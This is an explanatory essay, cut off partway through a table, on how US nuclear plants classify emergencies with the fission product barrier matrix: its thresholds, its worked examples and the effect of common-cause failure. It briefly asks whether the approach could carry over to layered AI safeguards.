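# The fission product barrier matrix in nuclear emergency classification, and whether it could be applied to AI safeguards

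## The three barriers and the four emergency classes

When something goes seriously wrong at a US nuclear power plant, the staff have to judge how bad it is and tell outside authorities by declaring one of four emergency classes. In rising order of severity, these are Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, and its glossary entry *Emergency classifications* defines the classes as sets of plant conditions that indicate various levels of risk to the public.

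Many of these decisions rest on a table called the fission product barrier matrix (the "barrier matrix"). Three physical barriers stand between a reactor's fuel and the public. For each barrier, the table lists the signs that it has failed or may soon fail, and a rule converts the state of all three into an emergency class. The generic version comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade body. NEI's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012) is the sixth revision of a document that plant staff call NEI 99-01. Non-passive reactors need pumps and power for emergency cooling, as nearly all reactors running in the United States do.

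### From the pellet to the containment wall

Reactor fuel consists of small ceramic uranium pellets. When a uranium atom splits, it leaves behind lighter atoms called fission products, most of them radioactive. Their escape is the main danger of a reactor accident. During normal operation, nearly all of them stay in the pellet where they formed. They keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency power supplies, and the resulting loss of cooling damaged the cores of three reactors.

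The first barrier is the fuel cladding, the sealed tubes of zirconium alloy or stainless steel that hold the fuel pellets. During operation, some fission products seep out of the pellets and collect in the narrow gap between pellet and tube. If the tube fails, they escape at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for its member states, calls this the "gap release". The far larger amount inside the pellets escapes only if the fuel gets much hotter. The IAEA's *Classification, Assessment and Prognosis During Nuclear Power Plant Emergencies* (2024) counts the pellet material and the cladding together as one barrier, while NEI counts only the cladding.

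The reactor coolant system (RCS) is the vessel, pipes and valves that hold the water that flows around the fuel and carries its heat away. The barrier, as NEI defines it, ends at the valves that can shut the system off from everything connected to it. The water always contains some radioactivity, which each plant's licence limits, so a leak from the RCS always releases some, though very little as long as the cladding is sound.

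Containment is the leak-tight structure around the coolant system. Each pipe that passes through its wall is a possible leak path, so NEI counts every connection as part of the barrier, up to and including the outermost isolation valve.

The number of barriers depends on the reactor design. The IAEA notes that in Canadian heavy-water reactors (CANDU), the tank around the pressure tubes is a fourth barrier. It also distinguishes barriers from the safety functions that protect them, such as cooling the core or removing heat from the containment. For example, a medium-sized pipe break breaches the RCS, but the plant may still be removing heat through it effectively.

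### Two reactor designs

The barriers take different forms in the two designs common in the United States, and the signs of failure differ with them.

In a pressurized water reactor (PWR), high pressure keeps the coolant liquid. The hot coolant runs through thin tubes inside large vessels called steam generators, where separate water outside the tubes boils into steam that drives the turbine. The tube walls are therefore part of the RCS, and the steam on their other side leaves the containment through pipes. If a tube breaks while a valve on the steam line outside the containment is stuck open, radioactive coolant can reach the open air even though the containment building is undamaged. Such a path around a barrier is called a bypass. Because a bypass is possible, NEI extends the containment barrier of a PWR along the steam and feedwater lines outside the building, up to their outermost isolation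 valves. Two other parts of a PWR matter below: the pressurizer, a tank whose water level shows whether the RCS is losing coolant, and the charging pumps, which put water back.

A boiling water reactor (BWR) has no steam generators. The coolant boils in the reactor vessel and the steam goes directly to the turbine, so in an accident the valves on the steam lines have to close. The containment consists of a drywell around the vessel and a wetwell, which holds a large pool of water called the suppression pool. Steam from a broken pipe or an open relief valve condenses in this pool, which keeps the pressure down. If the pool is too hot, it cannot condense the steam properly, so operators watch its temperature as a sign of trouble for the containment.

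### Defence in depth

The barriers are designed to provide defence in depth. As NEI describes it, this concept relies on several physical barriers, any one of which prevents the release of significant amounts of fission products if it stays intact. People living nearby should therefore be safe if fuel fails inside a sound coolant system, or if a pipe breaks inside a sound containment.

The word "significant" is important here because a containment leaks slightly even when it performs as designed, and NEI does not treat leakage within the design limit as a failure of the barrier. If the fuel inside is badly damaged, that small leakage may still matter. NEI therefore sets a second group of criteria alongside the barrier matrix, based on the radiation dose that people off site could receive from any cause. These criteria deliberately overlap with the matrix, and they also apply to accidents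 in the pools where plants keep spent fuel, which the three barriers do not fully cover.

The IAEA states the principle more cautiously, saying that a release might occur once two or more barriers have failed. Read literally, this conflicts with NEI's version, in which one intact barrier is enough to prevent a release. The difference is smaller in practice, because two failures can open a complete path for whatever the coolant contains. For example, a broken steam generator tube with an open steam line defeats both the RCS and the containment. NEI's own scheme also doesn't rely heavily on the last barrier. NEI holds that after severe core damage, an intact containment is not enough reason to stay below a General Emergency, because it is hard to predict how the containment will perform in those conditions.

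NEI also limits the barrier matrix to events that begin while the reactor is running or its coolant is still hot (above about 200°F, or 93°C). The plant has all three barriers only while it is closed up. Workers take the lid off the reactor vessel for refuelling and open other systems for maintenance, so NEI provides other criteria for a cold plant.

### The four emergency classes

Both NEI and the NRC's *Emergency Classification*, a page for the general public, define each class by the state of the plant and the expected release. They compare releases with the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) protective action guides, the doses at which authorities should act to protect people. NEI uses a guide value of 1,000 millirem (10 millisieverts) to the whole body.

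| Emergency class | State of the plant | Expected release | What the declaration sets in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be degrading, or there is a security threat | None that needs offsite action, unless safety systems degrade further | Operating staff come to readiness and take the first steps of the response. |
| Alert | Safety has degraded substantially, or could | Small fractions of the EPA guides at most | Emergency personnel stand ready, and offsite authorities receive current information on the plant. |
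| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed in a major way, or probably will | Below the EPA guides beyond the site boundary | Staff fill the response centres, monitoring teams go out, and the people needed for an evacuation nearby take up their posts. |
| General Emergency | Substantial core damage is present or imminent, and the containment may fail | Above the EPA guides beyond the immediate site | Authorities start the protective actions for the public that they planned in advance. |

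All four definitions address attacks separately. A General Emergency, for instance, also covers an attack in which the staff lose physical control of the plant.

The IAEA also has four classes, with some of the same names. Its lowest class is the alert, while the US Alert is the second lowest. The next IAEA class up, the "facility emergency", has no US counterpart.

Classifying an emergency too high can lead to an unnecessary evacuation. NEI warns that evacuations can do harm, and the IAEA lists road accidents and casualties among vulnerable people as possible results. The scheme therefore has to avoid classifying events too high as well as too low, and plants get little practice in using the upper classes in real events. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* that US plants declared 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts in 2013,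 and nothing higher.

### From a condition to a reading

Three easily confused terms connect control room instrument readings to an emergency class. An initiating condition is the event or plant state that warrants a given class. An emergency action level (EAL) is the preset, observable threshold that shows the condition has been met. A barrier threshold is the equivalent for a single barrier. It indicates either a loss, meaning that the barrier no longer holds back fission products as designed, or a potential loss, meaning a serious threat to a barrier that may still be holding.

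A coolant leak that operators cannot stop by closing a valve shows how initiating conditions and emergency action levels (EALs) fit together in a pressurised water reactor. NEI's initiating condition for an Unusual Event reads "RCS leakage for 15 minutes or longer", where RCS means the reactor coolant system. Small leaks are ordinary, so operators could not act on that wording alone, and the EALs supply the thresholds. The threshold is 10 gallons (38 litres) a minute for leakage from an unknown source or through the wall of the system, and 25 gallons (95 litres) a minute for leakage from a known source or to a place outside the containment. If a plant's licence sets a higher limit for leakage inside the system's normal accounting, the plant uses that limit instead.

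Now the leak grows. The charging pump that normally runs can no longer hold the water level in the pressurizer, and the operating procedure requires a standby pump or the crew's supervisor orders one into service. This meets the threshold for potential loss of the RCS. A different initiating condition now applies, any loss or potential loss of either the fuel cladding or the RCS, and the class rises to Alert. If the leak becomes large enough to require the emergency core cooling system, the RCS passes from potential loss to loss, but the class stays at Alert provided the cladding and the containment are sound. If the same water had been escaping through a steam generator tube, with steam blowing uncontrolled from that generator to the outside, the containment would also count as lost, and the plant would be in a Site Area Emergency.

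The example also shows how an EAL differs from a barrier threshold. The leak rate leads directly to one class, while the order to start the standby pump determines only the state of the RCS, and the class then depends on the state of the other barriers.

The barrier thresholds are symptom-based. They use measurements such as temperature, pressure, water level and radiation, and group them by the barrier they relate to. NEI also has event-based initiating conditions, which are met when a specific event occurs, such as an earthquake or the failure of an automatic shutdown.

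### Who writes the scheme and who declares

NEI writes the generic scheme, and the NRC endorses it as an acceptable way to meet the regulations. Staff at each plant then turn it into their own scheme by filling in the many blanks marked "site-specific value" with figures from the plant's design, licence and emergency procedures, and the NRC reviews the result. The NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* states that every operating plant must have such a scheme, and lists three successive revisions of NEI 99-01 among the guidance that plants may use. NEI urges plants to stay close to the generic wording so that two plants that suffer a similar event declare the same class.

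The emergency director is responsible for the declaration. In the first minutes, however, the control room crew must classify the emergency while dealing with the accident, probably with little help. Later, an emergency director in a separate response centre, who has advisers and more time to think, can take over the classification. To help the crew, NEI requires a visual aid for the barrier matrix, such as a flow chart or a table with boxes to tick.

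NRC rules require a plant to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after operators have indications that an EAL has been exceeded. The indications must be valid, so operators may check a suspicious reading against a second instrument, but the check must not delay the declaration. If an EAL depends on a laboratory analysis, the 15 minutes start when the result is available.

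NEI says the 15 minutes are not a "grace period" in which a crew may delay the declaration while it tries to repair the fault. The EAL for the leak in the example also has its own 15-minute period, and the two periods run concurrently. The emergency director should declare as soon as it is clear that the leak will last longer than 15 minutes. According to the summary of changes in NEI (2024), the seventh revision removed a general paragraph on not waiting to declare, but only because the notes to the individual EALs already contained the instruction.

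There is one exception, for a condition that operators correct before the declaration. Suppose the automatic shutdown fails and the backup pumps that feed the steam generators do not start. The reactor will soon have no adequate way to shed its heat, which counts as a potential loss of both the cladding and the RCS. If an operator starts the pumps by hand and restores cooling before the declaration, the emergency class depends only on the failed shutdown. If the plant is about to meet a threshold, the emergency director should declare as if it already had. The director may also judge that a barrier is lost or potentially lost when no listed reading indicates it.

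A crew that classifies an emergency from the state of the barriers can declare it without knowing why the cooling failed, and while the fission products are still contained. AI developers also layer their safeguards, which are meant to prevent, detect or confine harmful behaviour or use of a system. When one of these safeguards fails, somebody has to decide how serious the failure is. What does a nuclear plant gain by classifying emergencies from the state of its barriers, and would that gain carry over to AI safeguards?

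## How instruments show that a barrier is lost or potentially lost

To determine whether each barrier is lost or potentially lost, the crew compares its instrument readings with a table of thresholds. NEI's sixth revision has one table for PWRs and another for BWRs. Meeting one threshold is enough to put a barrier in that state, and meeting a second threshold for the same state doesn't change the number of barriers counted. The crew then applies the class rule. Loss or potential loss of the cladding or RCS means an Alert, loss or potential loss of any two barriers means a Site Area Emergency, and loss of two barriers with loss or potential loss of the third means a General Emergency.

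The table for Arkansas Nuclear One, a plant with two PWRs at Russellville, Arkansas, is an example with the site-specific values filled in. The values below come from the plant's classification procedure, Entergy's *Emergency Action Level Classification* (2022). Where the units differ, the value for Unit 2 is in parentheses.

| Barrier | Potential loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cladding | Core-exit temperature above 700°F; water in the reactor vessel down to a set level; no heat removal through the steam generators | Core-exit temperature above 1,200°F; coolant activity above 300 microcuries per gram; containment radiation above 750 (700) roentgens per hour |
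| RCS | Leak above 50 (44) gallons a minute; no heat removal through the steam generators; rapid cooling under pressure | Leak that requires emergency core cooling; containment radiation above 40 (50) roentgens per hour |
| Containment | Pressure above 73.7 psi; hydrogen above 4%; pressure above 44.7 (23.3) psi with too little cooling equipment running for 15 minutes; core-exit temperature above 1,200°F and no success in restoring cooling within 15 minutes; containment radiation above 10,000 (12,000) roentgens per hour | Open path to the outside when the containment should be closed; coolant leaking outside the containment; leaking steam generator that is also open to the outside |

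The pressures are absolute, so normal air pressure is 14.7 psi. Roentgens per hour measure the intensity of radiation in air.

### Fuel cladding

The most direct evidence of failed cladding is radioactivity in the coolant. NEI sets the loss threshold at 300 microcuries of "dose equivalent iodine-131" per gram of coolant. Dose equivalent iodine-131 is the amount of iodine-131 that would give the same dose as the mixture of iodine isotopes in the water, and one microcurie is 37,000 radioactive decays a second. Coolant reaches this threshold when about 2 to 5% of the cladding is damaged.

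The threshold has to be high because coolant activity can jump without any new damage. *Source Term Estimation During Incident Response to Severe Nuclear Power Plant Accidents* (McKenna and Glitter, 1988), an NRC manual, reports that the iodine concentration can rise as much as a thousandfold after a shutdown or a rapid change of power. It gives the typical concentration of iodine-131 in PWR coolant as 0.045 microcuries per gram. Even a thousandfold rise would bring that to only 45, though this is well above the standard PWR licence limit of 1.

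McKenna and Glitter's figures also allow a rough check on the 2 to 5%. They calculate that a gram of PWR coolant would contain about 6,800 microcuries of iodine-131 if all the cladding failed and the coolant kept what escaped from the gap. The threshold of 300 microcuries per gram is about 4% of that. Part of a PWR core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, and a coolant sample taken the day after the accident contained 13,000 microcuries per gram.

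This threshold can be slow. NEI warns that a crew could need several hours to collect and analyse a sample of highly radioactive coolant, and keeps the sample only as a backup to other indications. McKenna and Glitter say plants had to be able to produce a result within three hours. They estimate that the cladding in a PWR could begin to fail about 15 minutes after the core is uncovered, and that the fuel could melt in less than an hour. The 15 minutes allowed for a declaration start only when the laboratory has the result, so a crew that relied on the sample alone could meet the NRC's time limit and still declare hours after the cladding failed.

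Temperature is a much faster guide. A PWR has thermocouples (electrical thermometers), typically 10 inches (25 cm) or more above the top of the fuel. While water covers them, they measure the temperature of the coolant leaving the core, normally about 625°F (329°C). If the water level falls far enough, steam surrounds them instead. NEI suggests 700°F (371°C) as the threshold for potential loss of the cladding, because at that temperature superheated steam can form even in an intact coolant system. Superheated steam is steam hotter than the boiling point of water at the same pressure, and if it is present, the core is no longer fully under water.

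NEI suggests a thermocouple reading of 1,200°F (649°C), which indicates significant superheating, as the threshold for loss of the cladding. McKenna and Glitter say fuel tubes may start to buckle at about 1,300°F (704°C) and oxidation can become extremely rapid between 1,400 and 2,000°F. The fuel is hotter than the steam above it, where the thermocouples hang, so a reading of 1,200°F suggests that the hottest tubes are at or near the point of failure.

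A crew may have little time between the two thresholds. An uncovered PWR core heats up about 1°F a second, according to McKenna and Glitter. If the thermocouples kept pace, the reading would rise from 700 to 1,200°F in a little over eight minutes, which is less than the time allowed for a declaration.

Thermocouple readings can also confuse a crew. At Three Mile Island, technicians measured more than 2,200°F at some positions in the core and less than 600°F at others, and the plant staff rejected the readings mainly because they disagreed so much. The core was in fact badly damaged in some places and almost intact in others. McKenna and Glitter conclude that operators should not ignore such readings even when they conflict. They expect thermocouples to be accurate to within about 125°F below 1,000°F and to become unreliable above 2,500°F, so the 700°F threshold is in the range where the instruments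 work best. Some operating procedures require several high readings, such as five above 1,200°F, before the crew acts, and NEI lets a plant use the same condition in its barrier matrix.

A BWR has no comparable thermometer. Its temperature sensors are in the external piping and on the outside of the reactor vessel, and McKenna and Glitter consider them of little value for judging the core's temperature. NEI's BWR table therefore uses the water level in the vessel. The cladding is potentially lost when the crew cannot keep the level above the top of the fuel, and lost when the procedures require the crew to flood the containment, because by then the crew can no longer cool the core adequately by normal means. In older BWRs, the level reading can be too high if a pipe break in the drywell heats part of the measuring system.

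### Reactor coolant system

In a PWR, the main test is whether the plant can replace the water as fast as it escapes. The need for a standby charging pump marks potential loss, and the need for emergency core cooling marks loss. NEI lets a plant use a leak rate of about 50 gallons (189 litres) a minute in place of the pump criterion for potential loss, and Arkansas Nuclear One does so. Unlike the pump criterion, the leak rate requires a calculation, because the crew has to subtract the water that leaves the system in normal operation, for example for purification.

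The thresholds apply whether the water goes into the containment, into a steam generator or out of the building. NEI does not count steam or water that a relief valve releases as designed.

The RCS can also count as potentially lost before it leaks. In pressurized thermal shock, cold water suddenly chills a hot reactor vessel while the system is still under high pressure, and the stress could crack the steel. At Unit 2 of Arkansas Nuclear One, Entergy sets the threshold at an uncontrolled temperature drop of more than 50°F in one step or more than 100°F in less than an hour, if the pressure is also too high for the new temperature.

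In a BWR, a leak inside the containment raises drywell pressure. NEI sets the loss threshold at the pressure that automatically starts emergency cooling. A break in a large steam or water line outside the containment also counts as a loss if the crew cannot promptly close the line from the control room. If the break is smaller, high temperature or radiation in the rooms the pipes pass through indicates a potential loss.

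Operators can cause a loss of the RCS on purpose. In some emergencies, BWR procedures direct them to open the relief valves and keep them open, so that the pressure falls far enough for low-pressure pumps to add water. NEI counts the RCS as lost even though nothing has broken and the steam goes into the suppression pool, because an open coolant system is less able to hold back fission products.

### Containment

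Most of the potential loss thresholds for the containment concern internal forces that could break it. NEI sets the pressure threshold at the design pressure, which at Arkansas Nuclear One is about five times normal air pressure. A containment at its design pressure is probably still sound. Engineers test it at higher pressures when it is built. McKenna and Glitter list estimated failure pressures for six sample plants, and these are roughly two to four times the design pressure.

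NEI bases the lower figure more on the state of the other two barriers. In a PWR, the pressure can reach the design value only if the core has been without adequate cooling for a long time, so the cladding and the RCS must already be lost. The pressure reading then determines whether the event is a Site Area Emergency or a General Emergency.

A lower pressure also counts as a potential loss of the containment if the equipment that should reduce it is not working. Containments have sprays or coolers that start automatically at a set pressure, arranged in two or more duplicate sets called trains. The threshold is met if the pressure is above that set-point and less than one full train has been working properly for a period of at least 15 minutes. NEI includes the delay to give operators time to start the equipment by hand.

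Very hot zirconium cladding reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which is a threat because it can burn or explode. The threshold is the lowest concentration that can burn, which Entergy puts at 4% for Arkansas Nuclear One. For two of the common BWR containment types, NEI's threshold is 6% hydrogen together with 5% oxygen. At Three Mile Island, hydrogen ignited in the containment and the pressure spiked to 28 psi above normal air pressure, which the building withstood.

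The containment of a PWR can also count as potentially lost while its own pressure and hydrogen readings are normal. If the core-exit temperature passes 1,200°F, operators begin a special procedure to restore cooling. If the procedure has not worked within 15 minutes, NEI assumes the core will probably melt and then threaten the containment. The procedure counts as working if the thermocouple readings are falling or the water level in the vessel is rising. Here too, the emergency director should not wait out the 15 minutes if failure is already clear.

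According to NEI, the delay is based on studies of severe accidents, which found that such procedures can stop the damage in a significant fraction of cases, and that the containment is then very unlikely to fail. Declaring a General Emergency immediately at 1,200°F would sometimes lead to an evacuation for an accident that operators were about to bring under control. If the operators fail, waiting shortens the warning by up to 15 minutes.

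Actual loss of the containment is harder to detect than pressure or hydrogen. One threshold is met when the isolation valves should have shut but a path from the containment to the outside remains open and operators cannot close it. A filtered path still counts, because filters do not stop noble gases such as xenon, and steam or dust can make them ineffective. Another threshold is a leak larger than the design allows. A crew cannot easily determine the leak rate during an accident, so NEI leaves this judgment to the emergency director, who weighs the pressure inside the containment and the radiation readings outside it.

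A reading that does not change can also be evidence that a barrier is lost. When coolant escapes from a broken pipe inside the containment, the pressure, the temperature and the water level in the floor drains should rise. If the RCS is losing water and they do not rise, the water is probably escaping somewhere else. In NEI's BWR table, a pressure response that does not fit a loss of coolant is a loss threshold for the containment. The threshold has no numerical value because it depends on operators recognizing that an expected change has not happened.

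Operators may also vent the containment to keep the pressure from destroying it. NEI counts this as a loss of containment, just as it counts deliberately opening a BWR's relief valves as a loss of the RCS.

### One radiation monitor and three emergency classes

Readings from the containment radiation monitor alone can raise a plant's classification from an Alert to a General Emergency. Engineers calculate three set-points for the monitor, each time assuming that all the coolant escapes at once and that its noble gases and iodine spread through the containment air. They change only the amount of radioactivity. The set-point readings here are Entergy's for the two units at Arkansas Nuclear One.

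| Radioactivity assumed in the calculation | Reading, Unit 1 (Unit 2), in roentgens per hour | Barriers that count | Emergency class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant at the licence limit for normal operation | 40 (50) | RCS lost | Alert |
| Coolant at 300 microcuries per gram | 750 (700) | RCS and cladding lost | Site Area Emergency |
| Gases from the gap in 20% of the fuel tubes | 10,000 (12,000) | RCS and cladding lost, containment potentially lost | General Emergency |

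The monitor is outside the coolant system, so a high reading means coolant has escaped. If Unit 1 shows 100 roentgens per hour, coolant with only its normal contamination could cause that reading, and the crew counts only the RCS as lost. At 1,000, the coolant must have picked up fission products from failed cladding, so both the cladding and the RCS are lost. At 11,000, so much cladding has failed that the containment also counts as potentially lost. The crew can make each of these classifications without finding the leak or examining the fuel.

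NEI takes the 20% figure for the highest set-point from McKenna and Glitter's manual (the NRC's NUREG-1228). According to NEI, more than about 20% of the cladding has to fail before a major release can require protective action off site.

McKenna and Glitter, who give the figure, make a somewhat different argument. They report a consensus that less than 20% of the cladding would fail even in the worst accident analysed, if the plant's safety systems work as designed. The core would be uncovered only briefly, and the returning water would hold most fission products other than the noble gases. If more than 20% of the gap contents escape from the coolant system, the accident has gone beyond what the plant was designed to handle, and they call it severe.

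The 20% figure therefore indicates that safety systems have failed. It does not measure the condition of the containment, which may still be leaktight when the monitor reads 10,000 roentgens per hour. NEI still considers it "prudent" to treat the containment as potentially lost, which raises the classification to General Emergency. This is consistent with its general reluctance to rely on the last barrier after severe core damage.

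A real leak may release the coolant more slowly than the calculation assumes, or release only part of it. If only a tenth of the coolant has escaped, far more cladding has to fail before the reading reaches 750. A high reading is still strong evidence of fuel damage, but a low reading is only weak evidence that the fuel is sound.

Instruments can give wrong readings. At Three Mile Island, the monitor in the containment dome was inside a lead shield two inches (5 cm) thick, yet it gave almost the same reading as an unshielded monitor elsewhere in the building. McKenna and Glitter attribute this to a recorder with the wrong scale and a calibration that ignored the shield. During the accident, an operator also reported milliroentgens as roentgens, a thousandfold error. Later calculations put the true level at 700 roentgens per hour by 7:30 that morning, close to the set-points for loss of the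 cladding at Arkansas Nuclear One. Some monitors also fail with the needle in the middle of the scale, where it looks like a valid reading.

The wide spacing of the set-points gives some protection against smaller errors. At Arkansas Nuclear One, each is at least 13 times the one below, so a reading that is wrong by a factor of two changes the class only if it lies near a set-point. McKenna and Glitter likewise expect a plant operator to be able to use this instrument to tell a large problem from a small one, though not to measure the damage exactly. They expect it to read 1 to 100 roentgens per hour after a large pipe break with no core damage, and Entergy's lowest set-points are within that range.

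Each plant has to calculate its own threshold, which depends on such things as the size of the containment and the position of the monitor. According to Cooper Nuclear Station's *Report of Change and Summary of 50.54(q) Analyses*, Cooper, a BWR that in 2020 still used the fifth revision of NEI's scheme, treated a drywell reading above 240 rem per hour (roughly 240 roentgens per hour) as enough on its own to show that the RCS was lost. That is about six times the threshold for Unit 1 at Arkansas Nuclear One. At some plants, the monitor cannot distinguish escaped gas from radiation that shines through the walls of nearby pipes, and NEI tells those plants to look for another indication.

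### Readings that count against two barriers

The radiation monitor has a separate set-point for each barrier. Elsewhere, NEI puts the same threshold in two columns of the table, so one event counts against two barriers.

In a PWR, this happens when the steam generators can no longer remove enough heat. The fuel may then become hot enough to damage the cladding. The coolant also heats up and expands, and its pressure may rise until it forces water or steam out of the system. Both the cladding and the RCS are potentially lost, so the event is a Site Area Emergency even if neither has failed. At Arkansas Nuclear One, Entergy adds a second condition, that a senior operator has found it necessary to begin emergency cooling by another route, in which operators pump cold water into the coolant system and let hot water and steam out through valves.

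In a BWR, the shared threshold is a water level at the top of the fuel. A level that low means the RCS has lost a lot of water, so the RCS is lost. The fuel is about to be uncovered, so the cladding is potentially lost. The result is again a Site Area Emergency.

The BWR threshold is met when the crew cannot restore the water level and keep it above the top of the fuel, so a brief dip does not count. Operators first get a chance to lower the pressure and try any low-pressure pumps they have, but NEI says they must treat the threshold as met as soon as it is apparent that they cannot recover the level. The crew therefore has to predict what its pumps can do as well as read an instrument.

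If the situation gets worse and the procedures require the crew to flood the containment, another shared threshold applies, and the cladding is now lost and the containment potentially lost. Since the RCS barrier was already lost because of the low water level, the class rises to General Emergency. NEI cites risk studies indicating that the core could melt through the vessel in this condition and make containment failure more likely.

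NEI does not apply the shared thresholds for water level and heat removal when operators deliberately lower either one under a procedure. If a BWR fails to shut down, the procedures may call for lowering the water to the top of the fuel to reduce the reactor's power. NEI has separate initiating conditions for a failed shutdown. In unusual PWR accidents, the crew may deliberately reduce heat removal through the steam generators. The exception does not cover deliberately opening a barrier, which counts as a loss.

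With these shared thresholds, a single observation can count against two barriers. NEI explains that the double count leads to the appropriate class, which suggests that it chose the pairings with the class in mind. A crew that loses all heat removal through the steam generators has in effect met an EAL for a Site Area Emergency, because that loss counts against two barriers.

### Steam generator tube leaks and bypass

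When a steam generator tube leaks, assessing the RCS and the containment can require readings from two different places. The size of the leak determines the state of the RCS, while the state of the containment depends on whether steam from the same generator is escaping outside. NEI calls a generator "faulted" if, for example, its steam pressure is falling and the crew cannot control the drop.

| Leak from the coolant into the steam generator | Generator not open to the outside | Generator faulted outside the containment |
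|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 gallons (95 litres) a minute | No emergency | No emergency |
| More than 25 gallons a minute | Unusual Event | Unusual Event |
| Large enough to require a standby charging pump | Alert | Site Area Emergency |
| Large enough to require emergency core cooling | Alert | Site Area Emergency |

The third row shows the effect of bypass most clearly, because the same amount of water passes through the same broken tube in both columns. If the generator is closed to the outside, the leaked coolant stays in the plant's steam system, apart from small amounts that escape through seals and similar parts. In that case, only the RCS is potentially lost. If a safety valve on the steam line has stuck open, the leak bypasses the containment, so NEI also counts the containment as lost and the class rises to Site Area Emergency.

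In the table, a growing leak in a faulted generator takes the plant from an Unusual Event to a Site Area Emergency without an Alert in between. Steam is already escaping at the smaller leak rate, but the containment threshold applies only once the leak is large enough to threaten the RCS. A leak of 30 gallons a minute in a generator that is steaming to the outside is therefore still an Unusual Event, unless radiation measurements meet the threshold for a higher class.

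NEI counts only some steam releases as a loss of containment. Relief valves on the steam lines may open briefly as operators stabilize the plant after a shutdown, and this does not count. Containment is lost if a valve sticks open, or if operators deliberately release steam from the leaking generator for a long time to cool the plant. The deliberate release counts even if operators have no better way to remove the heat, because steam still escapes to the environment.

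The containment radiation monitor is of little use in a bypass accident because the radioactive steam never enters the air around it, so the reading may stay low while fission products escape. McKenna and Glitter recommend the monitor as a guide to core damage but explicitly exclude bypass accidents. The crew has to rely instead on the leak rate, the steam pressure and instruments outside the containment.

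A similar problem arises when a pipe carrying coolant breaks in a neighbouring building. NEI notes that radiation readings there may rise very little if the cladding is intact, and tells the crew to also look for rising temperatures or water in the drains. The leak outside the containment must be the same one that is draining the RCS. Otherwise, a minor leak in one building and an unrelated leak inside the containment could together produce a Site Area Emergency.

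### Operating procedures and missing readings

Many of the thresholds come from the emergency operating procedures the crew is already following. NEI tells plants to use the same instruments and values in both, so that operators do not have to watch separate sets of numbers to control the accident and classify it. At plants that follow the guidelines developed by owners of Westinghouse reactors, the procedures include colour-coded charts for functions such as core cooling. An orange result for core cooling can serve as the threshold for potential loss of the cladding, and a red one as the threshold for loss.

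A classification could be wrong if a barrier counted as lost only when the crew had opened the corresponding procedure, because in a serious accident the crew may be busy with a more urgent one. NEI therefore treats a steam generator as faulted when its pressure is falling uncontrollably, even if the crew has not yet reached the procedure for isolating it. Cooper Nuclear Station likewise says that its classifications do not depend on whether the crew has entered an operating procedure.

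The last row of the table, which is reserved for the emergency director's judgment, also covers missing information. If the crew cannot monitor a barrier, the director should consider whether to declare it potentially lost. NEI does not make this automatic, so a plant that loses its containment instruments does not necessarily move to a higher class. The director has to decide whether the barrier is likely to have failed undetected.

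NEI treats water level in a BWR more strictly. If the crew cannot determine the level, NEI counts the RCS as lost and the cladding as potentially lost, just as it does when the water has fallen to the top of the fuel. An unknown water level is therefore enough to put the plant in a Site Area Emergency. NEI's reason is that a crew without this reading cannot tell whether the core is getting enough cooling.

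## Whether counting barriers tracks the danger

In the barrier matrix, the emergency class depends mostly on how many barriers are lost or potentially lost. One objection is that this count treats the barriers as alike and separate. Accidents differ in how likely they are to get worse, how quickly they do so, and whether one fault is damaging several barriers at once. Two plants with the same count could therefore be in very different degrees of danger.

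The class rule is not a pure count, because loss or potential loss of the containment alone does not lead to an Alert, and a General Emergency requires two actual losses. But in between, any two challenged barriers (barriers that are either lost or potentially lost) make a Site Area Emergency, regardless of which two they are or how badly each is damaged.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

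The chance of losing every barrier depends heavily on whether the barriers fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three barriers fails in 1 accident out of 100, independently of the others. All three then fail together in 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 accident in a million. If a shared cause, such as a loss of electrical power, also defeats all three in 1 accident out of 1,000, the chance of losing all three rises to about 1 in 1,000, roughly a thousand times higher. Engineers call the loss of several barriers to a shared cause a common-cause failure. Strengthening individual barriers would hardly help, because the shared cause would still defeat them all.

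The shared cause also changes what a crew should conclude from the first failure it finds. With the same invented numbers, the chance that all three barriers have failed is as follows.

| What the crew knows | If failures are independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| One particular barrier has failed | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 11 |
| Two particular barriers have failed | 1 in 100 | About 10 in 11 |

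The matrix does not multiply probabilities, so it does not contain this error. But people who hear "Alert" may assume the other two barriers are sound, when whatever caused the first to fail may already be damaging them. NEI's shared thresholds correct for this in a few cases by counting one reading against two barriers.

### Following accidents through to a release

How much this matters at a real plant depends on how often the barriers fail together. Engineers study this with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model of how equipment failures and human errors combine into accidents. A Level 1 PRA models each accident up to core damage. A Level 2 PRA continues to the release and estimates the source term, the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive material that escapes.

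Azarm, Sullivan and colleagues (2013), in *Feasibility Study of Risk Informing Emergency Action Levels of Fission Product Barriers*, used a Level 2 PRA to examine a barrier matrix. The plant they studied was a BWR with a Mark I containment, the same type as the three reactors that suffered core damage at Fukushima Daiichi. The matrix came from a 1992 industry scheme that preceded NEI 99-01. Its rule for assigning emergency classes was much the same as NEI 99-01's, and it assigned an Unusual Event when only the containment was challenged.

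They first looked for accidents that would produce the readings in the matrix. A drywell radiation reading above the threshold, for example, required damage to more than 3% of the fuel and an open path from the reactor vessel to the drywell. A medium or large pipe break with failed emergency cooling would meet both conditions, as would a long station blackout, the loss of alternating current (AC) power from both the grid and the plant's own generators.

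For each accident, they then entered the failures into the model as having happened and calculated the chances of core damage and of a serious release. They counted a release as serious if it was early (generally within 8 hours of core damage, and at most 12) or if it was late but large (more than 5% of the iodine and caesium).

They ran eleven cases and listed eight of them with the resulting classes.

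| Accident | Cladding | RCS | Containment | Emergency class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment leak during normal operation | Sound | Sound | Lost | Unusual Event |
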